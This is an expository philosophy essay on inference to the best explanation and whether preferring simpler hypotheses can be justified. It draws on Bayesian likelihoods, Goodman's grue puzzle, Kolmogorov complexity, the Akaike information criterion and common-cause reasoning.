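# Inference to the best explanation and the justification of simplicity

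## How inference to the best explanation works and where it needs simplicity

Inference to the best explanation (IBE) is reasoning in which a person accepts a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its available rivals. A doctor uses it when she settles on the diagnosis that best accounts for the symptoms, and a physicist uses it when he believes in electrons because nothing else explains the experiments as well. IBE doesn't prove the hypothesis, which could be false even given the same evidence. Philosophers of science have used IBE to defend belief in things nobody can observe, and epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, have used it to answer sceptics who doubt that there is an external world. Much of the debate about IBE concerns simplicity. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, people tend to believe the simpler one. Philosophers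 dispute whether its simplicity makes it more likely to be true, and whether anyone could find out.

### Ranking explanations

Gilbert Harman named inference to the best explanation in a short 1965 article, which appeared in Spanish translation as Harman (2016), *Inferencia a la mejor explicación*. In his account, we compare the hypotheses that would each explain the evidence if true, and if one is better than the others by enough to reject them, we conclude that it is true. A detective reasons this way when he decides that it must have been the butler. Someone who trusts a witness makes two such inferences, first that the witness says what he says because he believes it, and then that he believes it because he saw it happen. If we then learn that the witness will profit if the jury believes him, we have a rival explanation of his testimony and no longer trust it.

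Harman also thought that ordinary generalisation was a special case of IBE. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who has seen many elephants, all of them gray, and infers from this that all elephants are gray, since that would best explain what she has seen. On Harman's account, she may draw this conclusion only if it explains her observations better than the alternatives do, such as that somebody arranged the sample to mislead her. If he is right, a fault in how people compare explanations would affect ordinary generalisations as well as the reasoning of detectives and physicists.

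He said very little about how to compare hypotheses. Presumably, he wrote, the comparison depends on which hypothesis is simpler, which is more plausible, which explains more and which is less ad hoc (less obviously tailored to the facts it has to cover). He granted that the exact nature of these considerations was a problem, but did not pursue it. Later writers lengthened the list. Cabrera's survey, *Inference to the Best Explanation*, collects several versions, with entries such as unification, precision and fit with what people already believe. These are theoretical virtues, features other than fit with the evidence that lead people to prefer a hypothesis.

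The same survey sets out the form of argument that most defenders of IBE now use. Some facts need explaining; a hypothesis explains them; no available competitor explains them as well; therefore the hypothesis is true, or in a more cautious version, probably true. Considering only the available competitors is a weakness, because the true explanation may be one that nobody has thought of. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, adds that the best candidate must also be good enough, so an investigator may accept none of them and wait.

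### Likely and lovely explanations

Lipton also distinguished two senses of "best". The likeliest explanation is the one most probably true, while the loveliest is the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. The likeliest explanation may not be the loveliest. For example, explaining that opium puts people to sleep because of its "dormative power" is almost certainly correct, because it claims hardly more than that opium puts people to sleep, but for the same reason it gives almost no understanding. A grand conspiracy theory, by contrast, is unlikely but would make sense of a great many things if it were true.

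If "best" means most likely, IBE is the advice to accept the most probable explanation. That advice is uncontroversial, but it doesn't help anyone work out which explanation that is. IBE is informative only if people can judge loveliness first and then use it as a guide to likeliness. Lipton believed that scientists do this.

In 2000 Lipton separated how scientists reason from whether they reason well, describing the lovelier explanation as the one that scientists *judge* more likely. That description could be true even if their habit were a bad one. Elliott (2021), in *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism*, quotes a stronger claim from Lipton's 2004 book, that the explanation that would give the deepest understanding *is* the most likely to be true. Defending the stronger claim requires showing that the habit leads to truth. Lipton saw the difficulty and asked, "Why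 should we suppose that ours is the loveliest of all possible worlds?" He had no answer, though he pointed out that the success of any other method of going beyond the evidence would be just as mysterious.

### Equal support and underdetermination

In many cases we can choose between hypotheses mostly on the evidence. Lipton's example is Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century physician who wanted to know why so many women in his hospital died of childbed fever. He considered epidemic influences, overcrowding, poor diet and rough treatment. But almost all the victims were in the first of the two maternity wards, and none of these hypotheses explained the difference. Infection explained it, because medical students were coming straight from autopsies to examine women in the first ward only. When Semmelweis had the students disinfect their hands, the women in that ward stopped catching the fever.

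The role of simplicity in Semmelweis's case becomes clear when we consider a rival explanation. Suppose an epidemic influence happened to settle on the first ward and happened to lift when the students began to wash their hands. This hypothesis fits everything Semmelweis observed, but it is surely a worse explanation than infection, so something other than fit must count against it.

Rival hypotheses have *equal support* when they make the available evidence equally probable, so the evidence gives no reason to prefer one to another. Philosophers call it *underdetermination* when the evidence leaves more than one hypothesis viable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes transient from permanent underdetermination.

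Underdetermination is transient if further evidence could decide between the competing hypotheses. Suppose a burglar left a size-ten boot print, and both suspects, Ames and Bell, own boots of that size. The print is equally probable whichever of them did it, but there is also blood on the broken window, which a laboratory can test. Tulodziecki, in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, describes a scientific example, the long rivalry between the particle and wave theories of light, both of which could account for refraction. An experiment eventually decided between them by revealing a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow, as the wave theory predicted.

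A tie between two explanations is permanent if no possible evidence could decide between them. René Descartes imagined an all-powerful demon who produces in him every experience he would have had in an ordinary world of rocks and trees. No test could reveal the demon, because the demon would make its result look the same as it would in an ordinary world. A detective with two suspects can wait for laboratory results, but no future result could show whether the rocks and trees are real.

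There are cases that fall awkwardly between the two. Harman (1988) considers a person who knows a few values of an unknown function, for example that F(4) = 8 and F(9) = 18, and who naturally supposes that F(X) = 2X. But the data are equally compatible with

$$F(X) = 2X + (X-1)(X-3)(X-4)(X-9),$$

because the added term is zero at 1, 3, 4 and 9. A reading at X = 2 would separate these two, since the plain rule gives 4 there and the contrived one gives −10. It would not separate the plain rule from all its rivals, because anyone can write a new added term that is zero at 2 as well. Each rival can fall to some further reading, and the supply of rivals never runs out. Harman's own answer is the natural one, that F(X) = 2X is simpler and less ad hoc. Harman, Ranney and colleagues observe that this only raises two more questions: what makes one hypothesis simpler than another, and why anyone should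 take simplicity as a sign of truth.

### Where the prior probabilities come in

Probability theory makes it easier to see what a tie in the evidence does and does not settle. The *prior probability* of a hypothesis H, written P(H), is the probability it has before one takes into account the evidence under discussion. The *likelihood* of H, written P(E|H), is the probability that H gives to the evidence E. (This is a technical use of the word, and it has nothing to do with Lipton's "likeliness", which is the probability that the explanation is true.) Bayes' theorem combines them to give the probability of H in the light of the evidence:

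$$P(H|E) = \frac{P(E|H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

To compare two hypotheses, write the theorem out for each and divide one by the other. The term P(E) cancels, and what remains is the odds form:

$$\frac{P(H_1|E)}{P(H_2|E)} = \frac{P(E|H_1)}{P(E|H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods. If the evidence supports two hypotheses equally, this ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

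Suppose that before finding the bootprint the police put the probability of guilt at 30 per cent for Ames, 10 per cent for Bell, and 60 per cent for everyone else together. Suppose also that the print had a probability of 0.2 if either man was guilty and only 0.05 if someone else was. Finding it then raises the probability of guilt to about 55 per cent for Ames and 18 per cent for Bell, but the odds between them remain three to one that Ames did it. If the blood matches Bell, and the probability of a match was 0.99 if he was guilty and 0.001 if Ames was, the odds become 330 to one that Bell did it rather than Ames.

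Hypotheses with equal support can therefore differ enormously in plausibility. Cabrera gives the example of coming home to find one bottle missing from a six-pack of beer. His wife may have drunk it, or beer-loving aliens may have burgled the house. Either hypothesis would account for the missing bottle, but he does not take the aliens seriously. The hypotheses differ in their priors, which in this case are justified by earlier evidence about who lives in the house and who drinks beer.

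Earlier evidence cannot favour the ordinary world over the demon, because the demon would have produced every experience a person has ever had. The likelihood ratio therefore stays at 1, and a person's odds on the ordinary world never change. If he favours it because it is simpler, that preference is part of his priors, and Bayes' theorem does not determine whether it is justified.

### The argument against relying on simplicity

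The worry can be put as an argument in five steps:

1. Among equally supported explanations, anyone who uses IBE must rank by simplicity or a similar virtue.
2. To rank by such a virtue is to apply an evaluative standard, a standard of what makes a hypothesis a good one.
3. No independent check can show that this standard favours truth.
4. A standard that nobody can check independently justifies no belief.
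5. So IBE justifies no belief in such cases.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to say which premise is false. The argument applies only to ties, so it is a problem for Semmelweis only against the stubborn opponent. It closely resembles the argument from underdetermination that Tulodziecki discusses. That argument's premises are that every theory has rivals that no data could distinguish from it, and that only agreement with the data bears on whether to believe a theory. Steps 2 to 4 can be read as an attempt to support the second of these premises.

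Defenders of IBE can deny that equal support forces them to rely on simplicity. In everyday cases they can point to background knowledge, as with the beer. Against the sceptic, some deny that there is a tie. Cabrera, in *Kevin McCain and Ted Poston's Best Explanations*, describes a popular view on which the ordinary world is the better explanation because it accounts for the continuity and regularity of experience, while the sceptic's alternative does not. Woodward (2024), in *Inference to the Only Explanation*, would reject this ranking because he holds that, with one exception, how well a hypothesis would explain things if true is no guide to whether it is true.

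Anyone who thinks simplicity can be counted will think it wrong to call ranking by simplicity evaluative. Some of the definitions in Cabrera's survey make simplicity countable, such as the degree of an equation or the number of extra assumptions a theory needs. Counting assumptions does not seem to involve a value judgement, although treating a low count as a merit might.

William Lycan defends IBE, but he gives the main reason to think that no independent check is possible. The check would require a set of hypotheses known to be true without any appeal to simplicity, and no such set exists. Cabrera suggests instead counting how many of the theories that have predicted successfully were simple. This would deny premise 3, provided that successful prediction is itself a sign of truth. Tulodziecki also turns to the history of science, but she asks whether a virtue helped scientists achieve the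 goals they had at the time. Those goals need not include truth, so a virtue could pass her test without undermining premise 3.

Others grant premise 3 but reject premise 4. Stathis Psillos holds that a rule of inference is justified if it in fact yields more truths than falsehoods, whether or not the person using it can show this. Philosophers who allow that IBE might be used to support its own reliability would also reject premise 4, since they do not require the check to be independent.

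Bas van Fraassen, the best-known critic of IBE, comes closest to accepting the whole argument. He thinks that simplicity and similar virtues give us reasons to use a theory but not to believe it. Susanna Rinard reaches much the same conclusion about the external world by a different argument. She argues that there are more ways for experience to mislead than to be accurate, so we should be more confident that things are not as they seem than that they are. She does not recommend giving up the belief in rocks and trees, but she thinks its justification is pragmatic and moral.

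## What simplicity is and whether preferring it is a value judgement

Anyone who ranks hypotheses by counting must first choose what to count. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* lists ten respects in which people call one theory simpler than another, and a theory can be simpler than its rival in one respect but more complex in another. Choosing a measure may therefore bring back the value judgement that counting was supposed to avoid.

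### Measures of simplicity

One kind of simplicity is parsimony. A hypothesis is more parsimonious the fewer entities it posits. Philosophers associate parsimony with Occam's razor, the maxim that one should not multiply entities beyond necessity. "Entities" can mean individual things or kinds of thing, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*, most philosophers who appeal to the razor mean kinds. They say, for instance, that dualism about the mind is less parsimonious than materialism, because dualists believe in two basic kinds of thing, mental and physical, while materialists believe in only one.

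Counting things and counting kinds of thing can rank hypotheses differently. Suppose something has damaged a lawn. One hypothesis, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Simplicity*, is that twelve rabbits did it. Another is that one rabbit and one badger did it. The second posits fewer animals (two rather than twelve) but more kinds of animal (two rather than one). So it is simpler if we count things and less simple if we count kinds, and both counts are correct.

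Counting kinds also requires a decision about what a kind is. A newly discovered particle made of familiar smaller particles in a new arrangement may or may not count as a new kind. A new sub-species of spider and a new form of matter would each add one to the total, but nobody would demand as much evidence for the spider as for the new form of matter.

People often measure the simplicity of equations by counting adjustable parameters, the numbers that a theory leaves to be set by the data. The straight lines *y* = *a* + *bx* have two, and the parabolas *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*² have three. Harman's plain rule F(X) = 2X and its contrived rival both fix all their numbers in advance, so neither has any adjustable parameters. Because the count applies to families of curves, it can't separate the two rules until someone decides which families they belong to. A theory with few parameters can also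 be very flexible. The curves *y* = *a* sin *bx* have only two, like the straight lines, but with suitable values of *a* and *b*, such a curve can come as close as we like to almost any set of points.

Karl Popper equated simplicity with being easy to refute. Three data points can refute the claim that some straight line fits the data, while it takes at least four to refute the claim that some parabola does. Nelson Goodman objected that "All maple trees are deciduous" is simpler than "All maple trees whatsoever, and all sassafras trees in Eagleville, are deciduous", but the longer claim is easier to refute, because an evergreen sassafras in Eagleville would refute it too.

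A theory is more elegant the fewer and more concise its basic principles are. Theorists often have to sacrifice some parsimony to achieve elegance. Astronomers who posited Neptune before anyone had identified it added a planet to the solar system, which let them explain the irregular orbits of other planets without complicating the laws of motion. Scientists can also disagree about elegance itself because they have different features in mind. Galileo rightly thought circles simpler than ellipses, which counted in favour of Copernicus's system, where the planets move on circles with smaller circles added. Kepler correctly answered that with ellipses he needed far fewer orbits and could reduce all planetary motion to three laws.

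### Grue

The length of a hypothesis depends on the language in which it is written, so comparing lengths does not settle which of two hypotheses is simpler. For example, the same circle has the equation *r* = *a* in polar coordinates and *x*² + *y*² = *a*² in Cartesian coordinates.

Goodman showed how far this problem reaches. Let *t* be some moment in the future, and suppose that every emerald anyone has seen so far was green. Two hypotheses fit these observations:

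- All emeralds are green.
- All emeralds first observed before *t* are green, and all emeralds first observed after *t* are blue.

The green hypothesis is shorter and doesn't mention time. Goodman then invented two words. An object is "grue" if it is green and first observed before *t*, or blue and first observed after *t*. It is "bleen" if it is blue and first observed before *t*, or green and first observed after *t*. In this vocabulary, the second hypothesis becomes "all emeralds are grue". The green hypothesis becomes "all emeralds first observed before *t* are grue, and all emeralds first observed after *t* are bleen", so it is now the longer of the two and the only one that mentions time.

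We might call "grue" contrived because its definition mentions *t*, and a person who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" could make the same complaint about our words. To her, an object is green if it is grue and first observed before *t*, or bleen and first observed after *t*.

Nobody believes that emeralds are grue, but we can't justify this by pointing out that "all emeralds are green" is shorter, because speakers of the other language could give the same reason for expecting blue emeralds. We need a reason other than brevity for using colour words like "green" rather than "grue". Perhaps green things really resemble one another and grue things don't. That seems plausible, but it is a substantial claim about the world, which we can't establish by comparing the lengths of sentences.

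### Kolmogorov complexity

Information theorists can limit the damage. They measure a hypothesis by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that writes the hypothesis out and stops. Write K<sub>A</sub>(H) for this length when the programs are in language A. The language has to be universal, meaning that a programmer could use it to write an interpreter for any other programming language. The invariance theorem then states that for any two universal languages A and B there is a constant *c* such that, for every hypothesis H,

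$$|K_A(H) - K_B(H)| \le c.$$

The proof begins with the shortest program for H in language B. Putting an interpreter for B, written in A, in front of it gives a program in A that writes out H, so K<sub>A</sub>(H) is at most K<sub>B</sub>(H) plus the length of the interpreter. The same reasoning works in the other direction, so *c* can be the length of the longer interpreter. Since neither interpreter depends on H, the same constant holds for every hypothesis, however long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes results of this sort as at least a partial answer to the charge that measures of simplicity depend on language.

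The answer is only partial because the constant may be larger than the difference in length between the two hypotheses. Suppose that in language A the green hypothesis takes 10 bits and the grue hypothesis takes 14. We can then design another universal language, B, in which the single bit 0 writes out the grue hypothesis and every other program consists of a 1 followed by a program in A.

| | Length in A | Length in B |
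|---|---|---|
| Green hypothesis | 10 bits | 11 bits |
| Grue hypothesis | 14 bits | 1 bit |

The length of each hypothesis changes by at most 13 bits between A and B, so the theorem holds with *c* = 13. But the green hypothesis is 4 bits shorter than its rival in A and 10 bits longer in B.

Changing the language can at worst raise one length by *c* and lower the other by *c*, so a gap of more than 2*c*, which here is 26 bits, guarantees that the order stays the same. If the lengths in A were 10 and 1,000 bits, every language whose lengths differ from those in A by at most 13 bits would preserve their order. But this guarantee requires restricting the languages to those near A. Otherwise, someone can design a language with a one-bit name for the 1,000-bit hypothesis, which makes *c* larger.

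Language B is obviously contrived, but to rule it out we need a standard for judging languages, and the definition of Kolmogorov complexity doesn't include one. Anyone who sets prior probabilities by description length has the same problem.

### Whether ranking by simplicity is evaluative

Once a scientist has fixed a measure and a language, she can count objectively, but she still has to defend the measure, the language, and treating a low number as a merit. Sober (1998), in *Simplicity (in scientific theories)*, separates three questions: what makes one hypothesis simpler than another, why the difference should affect what we believe, and how much weight it should have against other considerations. Counting helps answer only the first. Premise 2 of the argument against relying on simplicity, that ranking by it applies a standard of what makes a hypothesis good, therefore looks correct,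 but how much this weakens the case for relying on simplicity is still an open question.

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued in a 1977 essay that simplicity works in science as a value rather than a rule. A rule would dictate which theory to choose, but two scientists who share a value can weigh it differently and choose different theories. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's interpretation, Kuhn thought that the weight was a matter of taste that no argument could settle.

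Scientists differ over how much weight to give simplicity. The physicist Steven Weinberg wrote that he and his colleagues demand simplicity in their principles before they take them seriously. The biologist Francis Crick thought Occam's razor useful in physics but "a very dangerous implement in biology". This disagreement is poor evidence that the weight is a matter of taste. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets Crick as distrusting simplicity in biology because living things are so evidently complex, which is a reason based on the subject matter rather than on his preferences.

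In *Theoretical Virtues*, Schindler (2022) tested some of these claims by surveying natural and social scientists and comparing their answers with those of philosophers. Each group ranked the theoretical virtues in a definite order, and the three orders were very similar. Schindler concludes that theory choice is much more determinate than some philosophers have suggested. This counts only somewhat against Kuhn, because his claim was about how much weight scientists give each virtue. Two scientists may both rank accuracy above simplicity and still disagree about how much accuracy to give up for a much simpler theory.

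In the survey, social scientists in particular regarded simplicity as an epistemic virtue, one that bears on whether a theory is true, while philosophers did not. All three groups cared more about simplicity in a theory's statements than about the number of things it posits, although the philosophical literature on the razor is mostly about the latter. In the 2021 preprint of the paper, Schindler also reported that all the groups regarded unification (explaining many different phenomena with one theory) as epistemic and as independent of simplicity. Many philosophers list unification as a form of simplicity, so people who say they value simplicity may not all value the same thing. The survey can only show what scientists believe about simplicity, and the social scientists could be wrong that it bears on truth.

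Van Fraassen, who accepts simplicity only as a reason to use a theory, thinks that preferring it is a value judgement. Lange (2020), in *Putting explanation back into “inference to the best explanation”*, quotes him as saying that when we praise a theory as simple or explanatory, we express "specifically human concerns", which depend on what interests and pleases us. Van Fraassen compares these concerns to caring more about one sort of question than another. If a theory answers more of the questions we care about, we have a reason to value it, but this doesn't make it more likely to be true.

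The comparison is persuasive for questions, but it doesn't settle the matter for simplicity. A feature can please us and also be a sign of something else. People enjoy sweetness in fruit, for example, and it is a fairly good sign of ripeness. So van Fraassen can't show that simplicity is no reason for belief just by pointing out that we enjoy it. He also has to show that it isn't a sign of truth.

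Lange thinks that explanatory qualities can be reasons for belief, but that no fixed list of virtues improves every explanation. What we know about the explanations of similar facts may give us reason to expect the explanation of a given fact to have a certain character, and a hypothesis with that character then deserves more confidence. A biologist or a physicist can use this defence, but it is harder to see how it would help against Descartes's demon, since the demon could have produced everything we think we know about other explanations.

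So premise 2 has two readings. "Evaluative" may mean only that simplicity is a standard for belief, something by which people judge one hypothesis better to believe than another. In this sense consistency is evaluative too. We think worse of a hypothesis that contradicts itself, and we are right to, because such a hypothesis can't be true. If this is all that premise 2 means, then it is true, but it leaves open whether the standard tracks truth. (Some philosophers argue that standards for belief and moral standards stand or fall together, but that needs an argument of its own.)

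On the stronger reading, an evaluative standard serves our interests instead of the truth. Premise 2 would then be a serious objection to simplicity, but neither Kuhn's observations nor van Fraassen's comparison establishes it. Assuming it without argument means assuming that simplicity does not favour truth. This is a stronger claim than premise 3, which is only that no independent check can show that simplicity favours truth.

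### Whether simplicity makes an explanation better

Defenders of IBE might hope to justify simplicity on the grounds that simpler hypotheses explain better and that better explanations are more often true. Elliott argues that the first claim is false.

Elliott distinguishes two descriptions of inference to the best explanation that Harman and Lipton conflated. According to the first, we should be most confident in the hypothesis that would give the deepest understanding if it were true. According to the second, we should be most confident in the hypothesis with the most theoretical virtues. The descriptions agree only if a hypothesis's virtues indicate how good an explanation it would be if true, and Elliott describes cases in which they don't.

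In Elliott's case for simplicity, a friend has promised to pick up some sparkling water but arrives without it. Perhaps the shop had run out and she had her wallet with her, or perhaps the shop had run out and she had also forgotten her wallet. The second hypothesis is more complex because it gives two sufficient reasons for one failure. If it were true, we would understand why she came without the water at least as well as if the shop had merely run out. Elliott thinks that we should nevertheless be more confident in the simpler hypothesis.

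Her other cases follow the same pattern. In 1973 Uri Geller, who claimed paranormal powers, failed to display any on a television programme where the magician James Randi had given instructions for preparing the props. Geller said he was having an off night. The excuse is suspiciously convenient, which is a good reason to doubt him. But if he did have powers and was having an off night, this would fully explain his failure. A hypothesis's convenience doesn't affect how well it would explain the evidence if it were true.

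Elliott's verdict about *belief* in the sparkling-water case is open to question. She stipulates that the two hypotheses were equally plausible beforehand. Each makes it practically certain that the friend will arrive without the water, so the ratio of their likelihoods is 1, and by Bayes' theorem they should remain equally plausible afterwards. If the simpler story still seems more credible, this is probably because we know that people seldom forget their wallets, which is the kind of background information her stipulation excludes. But her claim about *understanding* doesn't depend on this verdict. Even if we should be equally confident in both stories, the more complex one would explain the friend's failure just as well.

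Elegant laws give a defender of explanatory simplicity a better example than missing wallets do. Some philosophers hold that explaining things just is unifying them, and on that view a theory that covers all the planets with three laws gives more understanding than one that treats each planet separately. Elliott replies that these philosophers are comparing ways of organising facts we already accept, whereas someone using IBE is comparing incompatible claims about what the facts are. If the planets followed separate laws, the theory with separate laws would correctly explain their motions, and the three-law theory would explain nothing because it would be false. More generally, Elliott says, complex theories explain complex situations as well as simple theories explain simple ones.

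This reply depends on the intuition that a less unified world would be no harder to understand in depth, once we set aside the limits of human memory and attention. People who don't share that intuition can resist the reply. But if Elliott is right, simplicity is not an explanatory merit, and someone who breaks a tie by choosing the simpler hypothesis is not choosing the better explanation. Elliott would keep the practice and suggests renaming it "inference to the best theory". Its defenders could then no longer argue that simple hypotheses tend to be true because good explanations do, and would have to show that simplicity itself is a sign of truth.

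## When the evidence itself favours the simpler explanation

Two hypotheses can both fit the evidence even though one makes it more probable. The evidence then favours that hypothesis without any appeal to simplicity, and sometimes that hypothesis is the simpler one. Such cases are a problem for premise 3 of the argument against relying on simplicity, which says that no independent check can show that simplicity favours truth. An independent check is sometimes possible when the simpler hypothesis is the one with fewer adjustable parameters.

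### A fair coin and a coin of unknown bias

Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and gets five heads in a particular order, say HTTHTHHTTH. One hypothesis is that the coin is fair. Another is that its chance of landing heads, *p*, is unknown, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The second hypothesis has one adjustable parameter, *p*, and the first has none.

If the coin is fair, the probability of this exact sequence is 1/2 multiplied by itself ten times, or 1/1024. On the second hypothesis, the sequence has probability *p*⁵(1 − *p*)⁵ for any given value of *p*, and we have to average this over all the values:

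$$\int_0^1 p^5(1-p)^5\,dp = \frac{5!\,5!}{11!} = \frac{1}{2772}$$

So the evidence favours the fair coin by 2772 to 1024, or about 2.7 to 1.

We can get the same figure by counting. If every value of *p* is equally likely, then so is every number of heads from zero to ten, and each number has a probability of 1/11. Five heads can come up in 252 equally likely orders, so each order has a probability of 1/11 ÷ 252, or 1/2772. Ten heads can come up in only one order, which has the whole 1/11. The probabilities of all 1,024 sequences must add up to 1, so a hypothesis that makes lopsided sequences more probable has to make balanced ones less probable. This is why Bayesian comparison penalises flexible hypotheses without needing a separate rule that favours simple ones.

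The penalty is small enough for evidence to overcome it:

| Heads in ten tosses | Likelihood if fair | Likelihood if bias unknown | The evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/1024 | 1/2772 | fair, by 2.7 to 1 |
| 7 | 1/1024 | 1/1320 | fair, by 1.3 to 1 |
| 8 | 1/1024 | 1/495 | unknown bias, by 2.1 to 1 |
| 10 | 1/1024 | 1/11 | unknown bias, by 93 to 1 |

Anyone could check these verdicts. Suppose a factory makes half its coins fair, gives each of the others a bias chosen at random, and records which is which. If the staff toss every coin ten times and then consult the records, they should find that about 73 per cent of the coins that landed heads five times are fair, but only about 33 per cent of those that landed heads eight times. The records don't depend on any preference for simplicity, so premise 3 is false for this case.

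Someone who accepts the argument could reply that it applies only to ties, and that this case was never a tie. That is correct, but it makes the argument much narrower than it looked, because people often appeal to simplicity when the evidence already favours the simpler explanation. *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?* (Huemer 2009) extends the point from parameters to the things a theory posits. When Le Verrier posited Neptune to account for the orbit of Uranus, he could adjust the new planet's mass and orbit to fit the observations. If he had posited 83 new planets, he would have had 166 parameters to adjust and could have fitted almost any orbit. Similarly, a detective who posits two culprits instead of one has twice as many motives and whereabouts to adjust.

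The size of the penalty depends on how the flexible hypothesis distributes its probability. If we know that the mint's coins always have a chance of heads between 0.45 and 0.55, and treat all values in that range as equally likely, then the likelihood for five heads rises from 1/2772 to about 1/1041. The hypothesis still has an adjustable parameter, but the fair coin's advantage has almost disappeared. So we can't tell how strongly the evidence favours the simpler hypothesis just by counting parameters.

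A third hypothesis is that a hidden weight in the coin favours heads and a hidden quirk in the way it is tossed favours tails by exactly as much. This is more complicated than saying that the coin is fair, but the chance of heads is again 1/2, so the likelihood is again 1/1024. Further tosses can't distinguish the two hypotheses, because every sequence is as probable on one as on the other. In the factory, the ratio of fair coins to coins with cancelling biases would be the same among those that landed heads five times as in the whole batch. Someone could still settle the question by cutting the coin open, so for most purposes the underdetermination is transient.

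This third hypothesis avoids the penalty because of the word "exactly". If we said only that there were two hidden biases of unknown size, the hypothesis would be flexible and five heads would count against it. Huemer points out that we can always raise a model's likelihood by fixing its parameters at values that fit, but that this lowers its prior probability, because the values could have been different. He thinks that a parabola with three specified numbers normally has a lower prior than a straight line with two. But this is a claim about priors, and the tosses don't support it.

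### Overfitting and the Akaike criterion

Statisticians have a similar problem when they fit models to noisy data. A model here is a family of hypotheses that differ only in the values of their parameters. The philosopher of science John Norton gives the example of a bus that arrives at 11:58, 12:04 and 12:02 on three successive days. The hypothesis that it arrives at roughly noon fits these times well enough. The hypothesis that it cycles through those three times fits them perfectly, but nobody would use it to predict the next arrival. Doing so would be *overfitting*, which means mistaking chance variation for part of the pattern.

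The statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out how much to correct for overfitting, and in 1994 Sober and Malcolm Forster introduced his result to philosophers of science. Norton (2021), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, describes this as a revelation in that literature, because it was a rule about simplicity that people could apply mechanically. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) gives each model a score,

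$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L,$$

where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters and *L* is the likelihood of the model's best-fitting member. Lower scores are better. For five heads in ten tosses, the best-fitting value of *p* is 1/2, so *L* is 1/1024 for both models, and they score 13.9 if the coin is fair and 15.9 if *p* is adjustable. For eight heads, the best-fitting value is 0.8, which makes *L* about 1/149. The adjustable model then scores 12.0 and wins. Ten tosses are really too few for the criterion, but they show how it works.

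The score estimates how well a model will predict new data after we fit it to old data. Norton uses the example of a coin whose *p* we estimate from many tosses. Our estimate will fit those tosses at least as well as the true value does, because we chose it to fit them, and on average its log-likelihood will be higher by 1/2. On a new set of tosses, its log-likelihood will be lower than the true value's, again by 1/2 on average. So the estimate's log-likelihood is, on average, 1 higher on the old tosses than on new ones. Each further parameter adds another 1 to this gap, so we should subtract *k* from ln *L*. Multiplying the result by −2 gives Akaike's formula.

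The derivation needs some assumptions, but none of them is that the world is simple. The new data must come from the same source as the old, and there must be enough data for the estimates to follow a bell curve. In Norton's version, one of the hypotheses in the model must also be true. He admits that this is awkward, because when we compare models that have no hypotheses in common, the assumption can hold for only one of them. Statisticians can drop this assumption if they add terms to the formula.

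Forster and Sober used AIC to explain why simpler theories predict more accurately, but a model that predicts well needn't be true. Suppose a coin's true chance of heads is 0.51. The hypothesis that the coin is fair is then false. But over 100 new tosses, its log-likelihood will fall short of that of the true value by only 0.02 on average, whereas an estimate based on 100 earlier tosses will fall short by about 0.5. So we would predict better by assuming that the coin is fair than by estimating its chance of heads from those earlier tosses. There is also a logical reason not to treat a model's AIC score as a measure of how likely the model is to be true. If a coin is fair, then its chance of heads has some value, so the claim that it has some value can't be less probable than the claim that it is fair. But the model that says the coin is fair often gets a better AIC score than the model that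 leaves the value open.

Norton thinks that describing the criterion's aim as predictive accuracy understates it. He points out that the quantity Akaike set out to maximise is highest when the fitted probabilities are the true ones. Archaeologists who map bone fragments to find out whether they came from one source or two have nothing further to predict, and only want the truth. He is right that the criterion aims at the true probabilities, but with limited data, the model most likely to get close to them may be false, as with the coin whose chance of heads is 0.51. A scientist who chooses a model by AIC therefore has a reason to expect good predictions from it, but needs further reason to believe that it is true.

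AIC and the Bayesian comparison can also disagree. Norton finds that in 100 tosses, AIC selects the fair coin if there are between 43 and 57 heads. With 42 heads, it selects the adjustable model. But if we treat every value of *p* as equally likely, as before, those 42 heads favour the fair coin by about 2.3 to 1. The results are consistent because the Bayesian comparison measures which hypothesis the tosses support, while AIC estimates which model would predict better after fitting.

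Finally, the criterion doesn't penalise a model for having been chosen to match the data. Suppose a coin lands heads 40 times out of 100, and someone then proposes the model that *p* is exactly 0.4. This model fits as well as the best member of the adjustable model and has no adjustable parameters, so its score is better by 2. Norton uses a similar trick to show that the formula gives no protection against a complex model in disguise. To rule the proposal out, we have to require that the reason for considering a model come from something other than the data we are fitting. Norton also objects when Forster and Sober apply the criterion's lesson to the choice between Copernicus's astronomy and Ptolemy's. He thinks that choice didn't essentially depend on noise in the observations.

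### Common causes

If your lamp and your computer go off at the same moment, there may have been a power failure, or the bulb may have burned out just as the computer crashed. Most people would believe in the power failure, and the timing supports them. A power failure would make the two go off together, whereas separate faults could have happened at any two times, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they happened at once. This is a better reason for their belief than the one they might give, that one cause is simpler than two.

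Sober defends many appeals to common causes in this way, by comparing likelihoods. To see how the comparison works, suppose that a cause is present with probability *c*, that an effect has probability *a* if its cause is present, and that it has probability *b* if its cause is absent. On the common-cause hypothesis, two effects share one cause but are otherwise independent. On the separate-cause hypothesis, each effect has its own cause, and everything about them is independent. The probabilities that both effects occur are then

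$$P(\text{both}\,|\,\text{common}) = c\,a^2 + (1-c)\,b^2$$

$$P(\text{both}\,|\,\text{separate}) = \bigl(c\,a + (1-c)\,b\bigr)^2$$

and if we subtract the second from the first, we get

$$c(1-c)(a-b)^2.$$

This is never negative, so finding both effects never favours separate causes. If *c* is 0.1, *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.1, the likelihood is 0.09 for a common cause and about 0.032 for separate causes, so the evidence favours a common cause by nearly three to one.

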